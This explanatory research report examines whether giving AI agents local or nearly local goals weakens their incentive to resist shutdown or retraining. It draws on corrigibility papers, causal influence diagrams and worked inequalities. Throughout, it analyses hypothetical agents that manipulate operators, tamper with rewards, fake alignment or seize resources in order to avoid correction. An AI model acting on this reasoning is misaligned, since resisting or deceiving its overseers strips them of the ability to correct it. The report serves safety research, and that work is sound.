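# Whether approximately local goals still weaken incentives to resist correction

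## What is a local goal, and why might it make an agent easier to correct?

Many AI safety researchers want artificial agents to be corrigible. A corrigible agent does not resist, evade or manipulate the people responsible for it when they correct it by shutting it down, changing its goal or retraining it. An agent here is any system that picks its actions by how well they serve some goal. Most goals seem to give such a system a reason to avoid correction, because an agent that has been switched off or given a different goal usually does less for its original goal.

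One way to make an agent less likely to resist correction is to give it a local goal, meaning one whose attainment depends only on what happens inside a specified domain, such as a computer simulation or the reward from a single episode of training. If nothing outside the domain affects how well the agent does, it gains nothing by interfering with people outside, including those who can shut it down. Real goals are at best nearly local, because outside events can still affect the domain. For example, someone can unplug the hardware that runs a simulation. It is disputed how much of the benefit remains when a goal is only nearly local.

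### Why most goals favour resisting correction

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) introduced the term "corrigibility" to the research literature in *Corrigibility*, which set four requirements for a corrigible agent. It should tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It should not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should tend to repair broken safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, or at least report them. And it should preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds other agents. Much of the later work focuses on shutdown, the bluntest form of correction. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, looks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Without the competence requirement, the problem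 would be easy, because a machine that does nothing doesn't resist shutdown.

The standard argument that such agents are hard to build is that, in the words of the computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Thornley quotes, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Even a robot that cares only about fetching coffee has a reason to stay switched on. Philosophers call this an instrumental incentive, meaning a reason to bring something about because it helps to achieve a further goal.

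The same reasoning applies to changing an agent's goal. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, a page on the website that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of a machine that cares only about filling the world with titanium cubes. If its makers give it another goal, there will be fewer cubes, so it has a reason to stop them. Soares and colleagues add that the machine still has this reason even if it knows its makers meant to give it a different goal, because it judges the change by its current goal. This argument is still the usual starting point. For example, *ShutdownMod* (2026), which describes a way to turn recorded agent runs into shutdown tests, begins from the claim that avoiding shutdown is useful for almost any goal.

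An incentive to resist correction only matters in an agent that can act on it. Thornley contrasts such agents with MuZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind. MuZero has no information that it can be shut down and no way to prevent it, so its operators can turn it off whatever its goal is.

Having a reason to resist also falls short of having enough reason. Soares and colleagues have a small model in which the size of the incentive becomes visible. The agent acts once, the programmers then press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. Compare two opening actions. One is ordinary. The other is manipulative: it costs the agent χ, measured in whatever it values, but it raises by δ the probability that nobody presses the button. Write *p* for the probability that nobody presses if the agent behaves normally, *v* for what the agent gets if it manipulates and nobody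 presses, and *c* for what it gets from shutting down. Manipulation comes out ahead exactly when

δ × (*v* − *c*) > *p* × χ.

Suppose the agent values its work at 100 and shutdown at 0, and the programmers will press the button with probability 0.5. Manipulating them lowers that probability to 0.1 but also lowers the value of the work by 1. The left-hand side is then 0.4 × 99, or 39.6, and the right-hand side is 0.5. The left-hand side is much larger because everything the agent values depends on its staying on, while manipulation only makes it slightly less efficient.

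A designer could reward the agent for shutting down by raising *c*, but would have to get the balance exactly right. Soares and colleagues also prove that if *c* is too high, the agent has a reason to get the button pressed. It might then do something deliberately harmful to persuade the programmers to press it. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility* adds that a balance struck at one moment does not last, because the agent's prospects change with every setback. A local goal also changes *v* − *c*, but needs no such tuning. If correction leaves everything in the domain as it was, being corrected and not being corrected are worth the same to the agent at every moment. The left-hand side is then at most zero, so any manipulation that sacrifices some utility leaves the agent worse off.

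Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects to the standard argument's step from "self-preservation would serve a wide range of goals" to "agents with those goals will probably preserve themselves". An agent may have many goals, including respect for human preferences. If we know only that self-preservation serves one of them, we can infer little about what the agent will do until we know its other goals and how much weight each has. There is also a well-known exception in the formal literature, the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) summarises it as showing that an agent will accept shutdown if it is trying to optimise a human's utility but is uncertain what that utility is. This requires first building an agent that is trying to optimise a human's utility, which nobody knows how to do reliably.

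Thorstad seems right that the content of an agent's goal determines whether it has an incentive to resist correction. The idea of a local goal is consistent with this, since it also relies on content. But the designer of a local goal doesn't have to get human preferences into it, and only has to keep it from depending on human decisions.

### The path test

Researchers at DeepMind and elsewhere use causal influence diagrams to say precisely when an agent has a reason to influence something. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) defines these as graphs with a node for the agent's decision, one or more nodes for its utility (the quantity it tries to maximise), and further nodes for other relevant events. An arrow from one node to another means that the first causally affects the second, and the arrows never form a loop. For the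 coffee robot, one arrow runs from the robot's decision to whether its owner presses the off switch, another runs from the off switch to whether the coffee arrives, and a third runs directly from the decision to the coffee.

The 2019 test for an incentive to control some event X deleted the arrows that carry information the agent does not need, then checked only whether a path led from X to the agent's utility. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) noted that this test includes events the agent cannot bring about. For example, a chess program would always have an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately. The paper therefore added the requirement that a path also lead from the agent's decision to X. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) states that an agent can have an instrumental incentive to control X only if a directed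 path runs from its decision, through X, to its utility.

Carey and colleagues illustrate this with a lecturer who cares about students' test results and must decide whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, which affects the results, so the lecturer has a reason to influence attendance. Illness among the students also affects attendance, but the decision has no effect on illness. The decision also has no effect on the reviews of the lecturer's latest paper, and those reviews don't affect the test results.

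The definition behind the test uses a counterfactual in which an agent follows its best policy, but X alone responds as though the agent had chosen some other action *d*. Everything else responds to the action the agent really took. If this changes the agent's expected utility, its influence over X matters to it. Everitt and colleagues write the utility in this imagined case as U_{X_d}. They say that an instrumental control incentive exists when, given what the agent observes, the expected value of U_{X_d} differs from the ordinary expected utility under every optimal policy.

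A missing path guarantees that there is no incentive. If no path runs from the decision to X, then X takes the same value whatever *d* is. If no path runs from X to the utility, then the utility takes the same value whatever X is. In both cases the two expectations are equal, whatever the probabilities and payoffs. Everitt and colleagues also show that if a path does run from the decision through X to the utility, some probabilities and payoffs produce an incentive, but the actual ones may produce a negligible incentive or none.

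Designers can also use the test to redesign a system. Everitt and colleagues consider a system that recommends posts to a user and is rewarded for clicks. A path runs from the posts through the user's opinions to the clicks, so the system may do better by stirring up strong emotions, because an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict. The designers could instead reward the system for clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original tastes. The posts would still affect the user's opinions, but no arrow would lead from the opinions to the reward. This works only if the model predicts what the original user would have clicked, unaffected by earlier posts.

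That example is already close to a local goal. In the diagrams, a goal gives the agent no incentive to influence the outside world when every directed path from its decision to its utility stays inside the domain. The agent then has no incentive to influence the off switch, the programmers' opinion of it or the company's plans for its replacement, because none of them lies on such a path. Outside events may still affect the domain, as long as the agent cannot affect them. A power cut might ruin the simulation, but if the agent can do nothing about power cuts, they give it no incentive, just as illness gives the lecturer none.

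A physical barrier, such as a sealed room, stops the agent's decisions from affecting people outside, but an agent that found a way through would still have something to gain from using it. A restricted goal removes that incentive by making the agent's utility independent of those people. Soares and colleagues favour removing the incentive over blocking the behaviour, which they compare to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

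### Turner's split universe

In *A world in which the alignment problem seems lower stakes*, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner gives a clear example of an agent with no reason to interfere with people. Turner imagines a universe in two halves, with people in the left half and a powerful AI in the right. The people get one chance to specify the AI's utility function, and after that, neither half can affect the other.

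The argument needs several assumptions:

- After the utility function is in place, each half evolves independently, and no communication passes between them.
- Neither party learns anything about how the other half has gone until the end of time.
- The utility of a whole history *h* of the universe is the sum of a part for each half: u(*h*) = u(*h*_left) + u(*h*_right).
- The AI follows causal decision theory, which means that it ranks actions by their causal effects (other decision theories may give different results).

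The AI's expected utility for an action *a* is E[u(*h*_left)] + E[u(*h*_right) | *a*]. The first term is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect which action is best. The AI therefore gains nothing by seeking power over the people on the left, however capable it is and however badly they specified its utility function.

Turner argued that the danger from power-seeking depends partly on the structure of the environment and does not follow from intelligence alone. He called the example contrived and did not offer it as a proposal. A commenter on the post observed, and Turner agreed, that the AI may still find it useful to preserve itself and gather resources within its own half. But it has no reason to do these things at the expense of the people on the left.

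Additivity makes the left half irrelevant to the AI's choices, while the separation between the halves prevents the AI from interfering with the left. If the AI's utility were instead the product of the two parts, success on the right would count for more when the left was flourishing. The AI's guesses about the left half could then affect which risks it took on the right, but it still could not interfere with the left half.

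Taken literally, the split universe has a perfect barrier, so the AI might care a great deal about the left half but be unable to affect it. A local goal is an attempt to get the same constant term with the border open. The AI may act on the left half if it can, but its utility function puts no weight on what happens there. However, people on the left can now also change things in the right half. If the AI can influence what those people do, its decision can affect the half it cares about through them. A local goal therefore requires both that the agent place no value on the outside world and that nothing it can influence there affects the domain in return.

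Correction comes from outside. Another commenter on Turner's post complained that the people must write down human values once, send them across and hope, because any report back from the right half would give the AI a way to affect them. The commenter added that this rules out every approach in which people watch an AI's behaviour and give it feedback. The complaint is fair, because although the AI in the split universe does not resist correction, nobody in that universe is in a position to correct it.

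A local goal makes an agent easier to correct only if the correction leaves the goal's domain alone. Suppose an agent cares only about its reward for the current episode, and its engineers retrain it only after the episode has ended and the reward is fixed. Retraining then changes nothing the agent values, so the agent has no reason to prevent it. Designs for boxed agents that optimise one episode's reward rely on this timing. If the engineers instead stop the agent halfway through an episode, they take away reward it would otherwise have got, so it has the ordinary incentive to resist. A goal can therefore be local with respect to one kind of correction but not another.

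Even a perfectly local goal removes only the agent's motive to resist correction. Everitt and colleagues note that an optimal policy may affect an event as a side effect even when the agent has no incentive to control it, so an agent with a local goal could still disable its own off switch by accident. It also wouldn't have any particular reason to be careful. Part of Thorstad's case against the standard argument is that an existential catastrophe would greatly hinder many of the goals an agent might have, which gives the agent a reason not to cause one. An agent with a perfectly local goal has no such reason if its domain survives the catastrophe unharmed.

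### When the goal is only nearly local

This report uses "leak" to mean any link that gives an agent with a supposedly local goal a reason to care what happens outside the domain. The agent might place slight value on outside events, or outside events could affect the domain. An approximately local goal is one that would be local except for one or more small leaks.

The path test is of little help here. It can show that an incentive is absent, but if there is any path, it shows only that an incentive is possible. The diagram uses the same arrow for a one-in-a-billion effect as for a certain one, and Everitt and colleagues say that their results do not help compare the strength of different incentives.

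One of two natural views is that the incentive to resist shrinks with the leak. In the inequality from Soares and colleagues, a small leak makes the difference between *v* and *c* small, which makes the left-hand side small. Resistance nearly always involves some effort or risk, which will outweigh the incentive once the leak is small enough. On this view, an approximately local goal is much safer than an ordinary one, and each reduction in the leak is worthwhile.

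The other view is that any leak is enough to make a strong optimiser resist correction. A sufficiently capable agent may find a way to resist that sacrifices almost nothing it values, in which case the right-hand side of the inequality shrinks as well. Thornley's first theorem describes the limiting case, in which the agent doesn't mind tampering with the button as such and cares only about what follows. According to the theorem, if such an agent even slightly prefers the button to stay unpressed, it will reliably try to prevent the pressing.

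## What links a local goal to the outside world?

Turner could stipulate that the two halves of a universe are independent, but a designer who wants a local goal has to confine it to a domain that runs on a real machine, with a power supply, a scoring program and people who decide how long it runs. Any of these can give the agent a reason to care about what happens outside the domain.

Such links come in two kinds. In a value leak, the agent gives some small weight to outcomes outside the domain. In a dependence leak, the agent values only the domain, but outside events can change what happens there. Suppose the agent's expected utility for an action *a* is

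E[u(inside) | *a*] + ε × E[u(outside) | *a*].

With a perfectly local goal, ε is zero, and nothing that *a* changes outside the domain affects the first term. A value leak makes ε slightly different from zero. A dependence leak leaves ε at zero but lets *a* change the first term through the outside world. In a causal influence diagram, a value leak adds an arrow from an outside event directly to the agent's utility, while a dependence leak adds an arrow from an outside event to something in the domain.

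*Simpler, cruder, virtual world AIs*, a post on an AI safety forum, gives an example of a value leak. People physically confine an AI until time *T*, then switch it off before reading its output. They try to make it care only about events before *T*. If there is a small chance that it also values what happens later, it might include something in its output to manipulate the readers, as long as this doesn't interfere with its goals for the period before *T*. According to the post, the scheme works if its assumptions hold perfectly but can fail if they are slightly wrong.

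The best-known example of a dependence leak is the chess robot. Omohundro (2008) argues that, without special precautions, a robot built only to play chess will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. The robot need not value anything except its games. In a talk on the paper, Omohundro (*AGI-08 Talk*, 2009) explains that the robot can't play chess if it is switched off or destroyed, so by its own values it should act strongly to prevent this.

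A value leak is a flaw in the goal, so a designer could in principle remove it by getting the goal exactly right. That might not remove a dependence leak, which comes from how the domain is connected to everything else.

### The machines that run and score the domain

The chess robot's games depend on the outside world because they take place in a processor that needs electricity and can break. This is true even though chess seems an ideal subject for a local goal, since its rules mention only a board and some pieces, and nothing in the outside world can change whether a position is checkmate. Arbital's *Cartesian agent*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates this dependence with the example of dropping an anvil on your own head. Besides making you experience the blow, the anvil would destroy your brain and end all your experiences. A failed power supply would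 do much the same to the chess robot.

A power cut that the robot can do nothing about still gives it no incentive to act. But if the robot can write to the data centre's staff or rent a second computer, its decisions can affect its games through the outside world. The same goal on the same hardware can therefore become less local when someone gives the robot more tools.

Something also has to measure how well the agent has done. Omohundro suggests that the chess robot might use an internal register that counts the games it has won. If its utility is the number in the register, the robot does best by running a small program that increases the number without playing any chess. His remedy is to define utility in terms of what the designers want to happen in the world. A goal about real games is harder to cheat on than one about the register, which the agent can satisfy by interfering with the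 hardware. But it also replaces the register's tiny domain with a larger one that is harder to close off.

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to maximise a reward, the scorer is typically a program on a nearby computer. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that tampering is possible whenever the agent acts in the same environment in which the reward is computed. Some versions of the video game Super Mario, for example, have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent might use this bug to set its own score. Every move in the sequence is an ordinary move in the game, so limiting the agent to ordinary moves would not confine its effects to the game.

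People often want to adjust the scorer too. In a hypothetical case from the same paper, an agent in a grid can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area and is meant to learn which its user wants. It finds that it can get more reward by changing its own reward function and avoiding correction. The link through the scorer leads directly to resistance in this case. Putting the agent in a sealed box for one episode doesn't entirely remove the problem, because its rewards are still stored in computer memory.

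### Abstract goals and physical resources

Even a goal about something with no hardware, such as a mathematical truth, may give a machine reasons to act on the outside world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example of a machine set to settle the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture that bears on the distribution of prime numbers. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, credit the idea to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who speculated that such a machine might consume the Earth to build supercomputers that could search through proofs more efficiently. In the version on the forum page *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, the machine converts all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware and exterminates humanity in the process.

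The machine can't change whether the hypothesis is true, but its goal is to settle the question, and a physical computer has to find the proof or disproof. More computers would probably let it succeed sooner. This is a dependence leak, because the machine need not value anything about the solar system. Protecting the domain wouldn't remove the leak, since more processors would still be useful to the machine even in a bunker with a guaranteed power supply.

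Benson-Tilsen and Soares formalize this argument. Their model divides the universe into regions, and the agent's utility is the sum of a part for each region, as in Turner's example, but the agent can collect resources in one region and use them in another. Suppose that nothing that happens in region *h*, where people live, affects the agent's utility. Suppose also that some way of extracting resources from *h* returns at least as many resources as it uses, and that the agent could get more utility elsewhere with these resources than without them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal strategy then extracts resources from *h*.

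"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" describes a "Bit Universe" in which each region is a row of *m* cells, and each cell contains a 0, a 1 or an X, which stands for disorder. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in every region except one, *h*, which it doesn't care about. It can burn a 0 or a 1 anywhere, which permanently turns the cell into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. If the other regions start with at least *m* zeros between them, every optimal strategy burns all the cells in *h*, or all but one, so the agent's indifference to *h* does not protect that region. By contrast, Turner's AI leaves people alone, but only because nothing can cross from their half of the universe to its own.

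The theorem assumes that the agent can profitably take resources from *h*. People may defend their property well enough that taking it would use more resources than it gains, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that an agent will trade when trading yields more than force. They find it implausible that a superintelligent agent would decide the Earth's resources were not worth taking, given that each square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day. The assumption could easily be false for a weaker agent.

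A designer could instead try to remove the incentive to acquire computing power by asking only for the best answer that one particular computer can find. *Virtual models of virtual AIs in virtual worlds*, another forum post, records a failed attempt to do this. The AI was to find the action with the highest expected score that "machine A" could compute, and it was told that it was machine A. It could then assume that machine A can compute whatever it computes itself. That assumption would stop being true if the AI were modified, so the AI had a reason not to modify itself, as the designer wanted. But the same reason gave it an incentive to resist correction by stopping anyone else from modifying it, and it might set aside part of itself to manipulate the outside world for that purpose.

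### Later episodes and learned goals

Many training schemes divide an agent's work into episodes, and the designers may hope that the agent will care only about its reward in the current one. If it gives even a little weight to later episodes (a value leak), it has some reason to influence what happens between episodes, including whether anyone retrains it. The weight on each later episode might be tiny, but it could add up over thousands of episodes.

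The scheme that confines an AI until time *T* also has to deal with a dependence leak. *Simpler, cruder, virtual world AIs* warns that it isn't safe to watch the AI at work before *T*, because what people see may lead them to intervene. The AI would then have a reason to influence what they see, even if it didn't care about anything after *T*. The designers can avoid this by not looking until the AI has finished, but then they can't stop it if it goes wrong.

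An agent might come to value later episodes even though nobody intended it to. Developers choose the training signal, and training finds a program that scores well on it. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, note that a search through a rich enough space of programs may find one that is itself an optimiser, with aims that don't exactly match those of the search. They add that such a program has an instrumental incentive to appear aligned.

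Suppose developers reward an agent for winning its current game of chess, but training makes it value winning chess games in general. If no move in one game affects the next, the agent will play just as the developers intended, and they won't be able to detect the difference from its scores. But it also cares about winning all its future games, and therefore about whether anyone retrains it. A mismatch doesn't always produce a leak, because the learned goal could also be narrower than the intended one. For example, an agent might care only about capturing the queen.

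The path test can't detect a leak of this kind, because it applies to the objective that the designers put in the diagram. Everitt and colleagues limit their analysis of reward tampering to this objective and leave aside whether a learned model that is itself an optimiser will pursue it. A proof that the intended goal is local therefore doesn't show that the learned goal is local.

### Doubt about where the boundary lies

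Even an agent with exactly the intended goal may be unsure what the goal refers to. Demski and Garrabrant discuss "ontological crises", in which an agent discovers that its model of the world, or even its goal, uses concepts that don't match reality. Suppose an agent's goal concerns "the contents of the simulation", and it learns that the simulation is a pattern of electric charges in a memory chip. Its goal might be about the pattern, the chip, or any computer that runs the same program. If someone copies the simulation to a second machine, the agent has to decide whether events there count too.

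Doubt about how to interpret a goal acts much like a value leak. If the agent gives probability *p* to an interpretation on which outside events matter, those events get weight *p* in its expected utility, just as a leak gives them weight ε. (This assumes that the agent can measure both interpretations on a common scale, which is not obvious.) Omohundro argues that self-improving systems will try to work out exactly what their goals are, because their future versions will act on them. The agent may therefore resolve its doubt, but it might do so by settling on the interpretation on which outside events matter.

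*Virtual models of virtual AIs in virtual worlds* proposes an AI that knows the rules of the virtual machine it runs in. The AI weighs the hypothesis that its model of the virtual world is entirely correct against the hypothesis that random bits sometimes flip. Interference from the real world would look to the AI like flipped bits. The designers reward it for shutting itself down once it is confident enough that bits sometimes flip.

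*AIs in virtual worlds* works out how precisely the designers can set the threshold. Let γ be the AI's discount factor, so that a reward one turn later is worth γ times as much as the same reward now. Let *p* be a probability of outside influence above which the AI should always shut down, and *q* a lower probability below which it should never do so. The post proves that a suitable reward function exists if

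[(1 − *p*)/*p*] ÷ [(1 − *q*)/*q*] < 1 − γ.

If γ is 0.9 and *p* is 0.5, then *q* has to be less than 1/11, or about 0.09. Between 0.09 and 0.5, the theorem doesn't determine what the AI will do. If γ is 0.99, *q* has to be less than about 0.01, so the range of doubt without a guarantee is wider for a more patient agent. The scheme also makes correction harder, because engineers who edit the AI's code while it runs are an outside influence too, and an AI that noticed them would shut itself down. It would not resist them, but they could not improve it without stopping it.

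### Is there any such thing as a clean boundary?

Demski and Garrabrant raise a more basic problem, which is that most of the theory of rational agents describes agents that stand outside their environment, while real agents are part of theirs. They illustrate the difference with Alexei, who is playing a video game, and Emmy, who is inside the world she is trying to affect. Alexei sees the game only through the screen, affects it only through the controller, and never has to think about himself, because he isn't in it. Emmy is smaller than her world, so she can't hold a complete model of it. She is also made of the same materials as her world, so it can alter her, and she can alter herself.

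The main formal model of an agent like Alexei is AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call it a Cartesian dualist because it treats its own policy as something fixed that its environment cannot change. Arbital's *Cartesian agent-environment boundary* explains that nothing in such a universe can kill the agent or modify its processing, because the universe can only send it sensory information. An agent that believed this could not represent its own retraining, so it would have trouble planning against it. But its acceptance of correction would rest on a false belief, which a more capable agent might not share.

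If an agent has no clean boundary with the world, neither does a simulation running on a computer in that world. Calling the simulation a closed domain is a modelling assumption, and so are the separate regions in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model. They admit that real physics has no intrinsic boundaries between regions, and say that their model can represent the agent's death only crudely, for example through a rule that the agent loses every action that has an effect.

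Researchers have made some progress on agents like Emmy, but they don't yet have a satisfactory theory. Wyeth and Hutter studied a version of AIXI that predicts its own actions along with everything else. They proved that if an adversary chooses the actions, this version can fail to learn even an environment that repeats each action back to it. A modified version does learn environments with no randomness. They think more highly of reflective AIXI, a variant that can reason about agents as powerful as itself but needs unlimited computing power. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), researchers who study a single reinforcement learner typically assume a clean separation between agent and environment.

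An assumption can be useful even if it is only approximately true. Engineers assume that a processor executes its program exactly, which is almost always correct, although stray radiation occasionally flips a bit. *Cartesian Frames* (2021) treats each way of dividing the world into an agent and an environment as a "frame", without claiming that the division matches one in nature. One aim, according to *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, is to make ideas such as input and output easier to approximate, so that less depends on exactly where the boundary goes. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes agents built from language models as a predictive core attached to separately engineered software. The boundary between the two makes the agents easier to govern and equip with tools, but it also limits how well they control what they do.

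This reply seems right but incomplete. Engineers can ignore stray bit flips partly because nothing is trying to cause them. Similarly, the Super Mario bug hardly matters to ordinary players, but a program that searches for the highest possible score would gain from finding it. So the rarity of accidental failures is only weak evidence that a boundary will hold against an agent that benefits from a failure.

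### Correction is itself a dependence leak

Shutdown comes from outside the domain and stops the work inside it. The operators' decision to shut down the chess robot affects its games, which is enough to link its goal to the outside world, even if that goal isn't about the operators.

A chess robot would normally resist changes to its goal too, such as having checkers added to it. But *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) allows that the robot might accept the change if it were convinced that the alternative, such as being shut down, was worse.

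Correction also differs from most other outside events because the agent can usually influence it. A storm can cut the power however the robot behaves, but operators are supposed to watch the robot and press the button if it behaves badly, so its decisions affect theirs by design. The designers could remove this influence by having a timer press the button at a fixed hour that the robot cannot change. The robot would then have no reason to deceive its operators about its behaviour, but they would have no way to stop it early. Better insulation can't solve this problem, because whenever correction responds to the agent's behaviour and interrupts its work, the agent can affect how well it achieves its goal by influencing the people who correct it.

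Waiting until the match is over to retrain the chess robot would avoid the problem, as it does for an agent that cares only about one episode, but only if the robot places no value on the next match.

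## Does a weaker link mean a weaker incentive to resist correction?

If resisting correction always has some downside for an agent, a small enough leak should make the gain from resisting too small to outweigh it. How small the leak must be depends on the size of the downside, and the comparison between gain and downside differs for value leaks and dependence leaks.

### The case that small leaks are harmless

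Suppose an agent that cares about a simulation has a value leak of weight ε. It has one chance to resist correction, which would succeed with probability *p* and bring it an outside gain *G*. (*G* is what the gain would be worth to the agent if it gave the outside full weight.) Let *c* be the expected cost of the attempt, including whatever the agent expects to lose if it fails. The agent resists if

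*p* × ε × *G* > *c*.

Suppose everything the agent could achieve inside the simulation is worth 1, *p* is 0.5, *G* is 10 and *c* is 0.02. These values are only illustrative, because nobody has measured them for a real system. An agent that gave full weight to outcomes outside the simulation would expect to gain 5 by resisting, which is 250 times the cost. The expected gain equals the cost when ε is 0.02 ÷ (0.5 × 10), or 0.004. An agent with ε = 0.001 expects to gain only 0.005, so it accepts correction. Its margin, the amount by which it prefers accepting correction to resisting, is 0.02 − 0.005, or 0.015.

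The argument holds as long as ε stays below 0.004, so the designers don't have to reduce it to zero or know its exact value. They can also raise this threshold by changing the other quantities. For example, if better security halves the agent's chance of success, the threshold doubles to 0.008.

The gain from resisting is proportional to the leak, but the agent's behaviour in any one situation is not. Cutting ε from 0.4 to 0.04 removes nine tenths of the gain but doesn't change what the agent does, because both values are far above the threshold. Cutting it from 0.005 to 0.003 crosses the threshold and changes the agent's decision. Behaviour becomes closer to proportional when the agent faces many situations, some where it would lose little by resisting and others where it would lose a lot. If the thresholds were spread evenly between 0 and 0.01, an agent with ε = 0.001 would resist in a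 tenth of the situations, and halving ε would halve that share. This is probably the best sense in which a smaller leak makes an agent proportionally safer, although the agent might need to resist successfully only once.

The argument relies on *G* being modest. If the domain is one simulation and the outside is the rest of the world, *G* could be much larger than 10. With *G* = 1,000, the threshold falls to 0.00004, and the agent with ε = 0.001 resists. The designers therefore have to keep ε × *G* small, and a small ε doesn't guarantee that.

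The argument that a small value leak is safe also relies on resistance making the agent lose something inside its domain. Suppose the only downside of resisting is a punishment after the simulation has ended. The agent weights both that punishment and the benefit of resisting by ε, so ε cancels from the inequality. An agent with ε = 0.001 would then resist whenever an agent that gave the outside full weight would.

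### When the agent values nothing outside

For a dependence leak, replace ε × *G* with *q* × *L*. Here *q* is the chance that someone will interrupt the work if the agent does nothing to prevent it, and *L* is how much the agent would lose inside the domain. The agent resists if

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*.

This is the inequality from Soares and colleagues with different symbols. The product *p* × *q* is how much resistance lowers the chance of a shutdown, and *L* is the difference between carrying on and stopping.

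Suppose *p* is still 0.5 and *c* is still 0.02, and an interruption would destroy everything the agent cares about, so *L* is 1. If *q* is 0.3, the agent expects to gain 0.15 by resisting, which is more than *c*, so it resists even though it values nothing outside the scope of its local goal. If *q* is 0.01, it expects to gain only 0.005, which is less than *c*, so it accepts correction.

| Agent | Expected gain from resisting | Margin | Choice |
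|---|---|---|---|
| Full weight on the outside (ε = 1) | 5 | −4.98 | Resists |
| Small value leak (ε = 0.001) | 0.005 | 0.015 | Accepts |
| Dependence leak, *q* = 0.3 | 0.15 | −0.13 | Resists |
| Dependence leak, *q* = 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.015 | Accepts |
| Both leaks, ε = 0.001 and *q* = 0.3 | 0.155 | −0.135 | Resists |

"The size of the leak" can therefore mean either how much the agent cares about what happens outside its domain or how much outside events can affect the domain. Removing the value leak from the agent in the last row would reduce its expected gain only from 0.155 to 0.15. So a test showing that an agent hardly cares about outside events is no evidence that it will accept an interruption.

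A low *q* is also a strange thing to rely on, because it means that the operators rarely interrupt the agent, and correction matters most when they do. If the agent notices an engineer reaching for the switch, *q* is close to 1, and its expected gain from resisting rises to about 0.5, or 25 times what it loses by resisting. The agent might cooperate through 99 runs and resist in the hundredth, the only one that needed correcting. A low average *q* protects the operators only if the agent can't tell when correction is coming, or finds out too late to resist.

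Reducing *L* seems more dependable. If the operators save the simulation's state and always resume it later, an interruption only delays the agent. Suppose this reduces *L* to 0.03. Even if an interruption is certain, the agent then expects to gain only 0.015 by resisting, which is less than it loses by resisting. But this works only for pauses, and not if the engineers intend to change the agent's goal halfway through or never to restart the simulation.

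### Which motives does locality change?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a fuller account of what enters into such a choice in a 2025 essay, part of a series called *How do we solve the alignment problem?*. He is concerned with AIs that "go rogue" by seeking power in ways their designers did not intend. An AI's choice is between its best rogue option and its best non-rogue option, and besides the chance of success it depends on four factors:

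- *Satisfaction* is how good the non-rogue option is from the AI's point of view.
- *Ambition* is how much the AI values the power it would have if it succeeded.
- *Inhibition* is how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get there.
- *Failure aversion* is how much it dislikes trying and failing.

Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could hack into her company's payment system. She thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with about $10 million, after which she would have to live abroad under a false identity. She would have a use for the money, but she may like her job, object to lying and stealing, and fear getting caught. Any of these could be enough to stop her.

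A nearly local goal mainly affects ambition and satisfaction. A small value leak leaves the agent with little ambition, because it cares little about what power over the outside world would bring. Satisfaction may also be high. If the only threat to the agent's work is a 1% chance of interruption, the agent already expects to get 99% of everything it cares about, so power could be worth at most the remaining 1%. If the chance of interruption were 30% (*q* = 0.3), power could be worth up to 30%.

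Locality doesn't inhibit the agent, since a goal about the contents of a simulation gives it no reason to mind lying to an engineer. The designers could train the agent to be averse to harming people, but this might create a value leak. Carlsmith mentions that an AI could interpret "harmlessness" as including minimising harm in the distant future, even if its designers never intended this. The leak would then have no time limit.

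Failure aversion may fall as a goal becomes more local. The employee fears prison because she cares about the years she would spend there. An agent that cares only about the current episode has no such fear, so a threat to delete it next week won't deter it. Here ε cancels, because the agent is both less tempted by the outside world and less afraid of it. A designer who makes a goal more local should therefore check which existing deterrents depend on the agent caring about the future.

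Carlsmith treats time as a separate prerequisite for going rogue. The AI must care about consequences far enough ahead to acquire power and then use it. If it has to finish a coding task in ten minutes, it may not have time to hack into extra computers, however useful they would be. A short time limit can therefore rule some plans out altogether. But blocking a shutdown command might take only seconds, so a time limit protects better against large-scale power-seeking than against resistance to correction.

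Giving an agent a local goal is a form of what Carlsmith calls "motivation control", which shapes what an AI wants. He also describes "option control", which shapes what an AI can do, and expects both to remain important. Combining them is attractive for a value leak because *p* and ε are multiplied in the inequality, so a tenfold reduction in each makes the expected gain a hundred times smaller. Carlsmith thinks it is much less clear that AIs will by default have enough incentive to go rogue than that they will be capable planners with goals in the world. The main exception is an AI that could take over so easily that inhibition and failure hardly matter.

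### Something can be valuable without being worth pursuing

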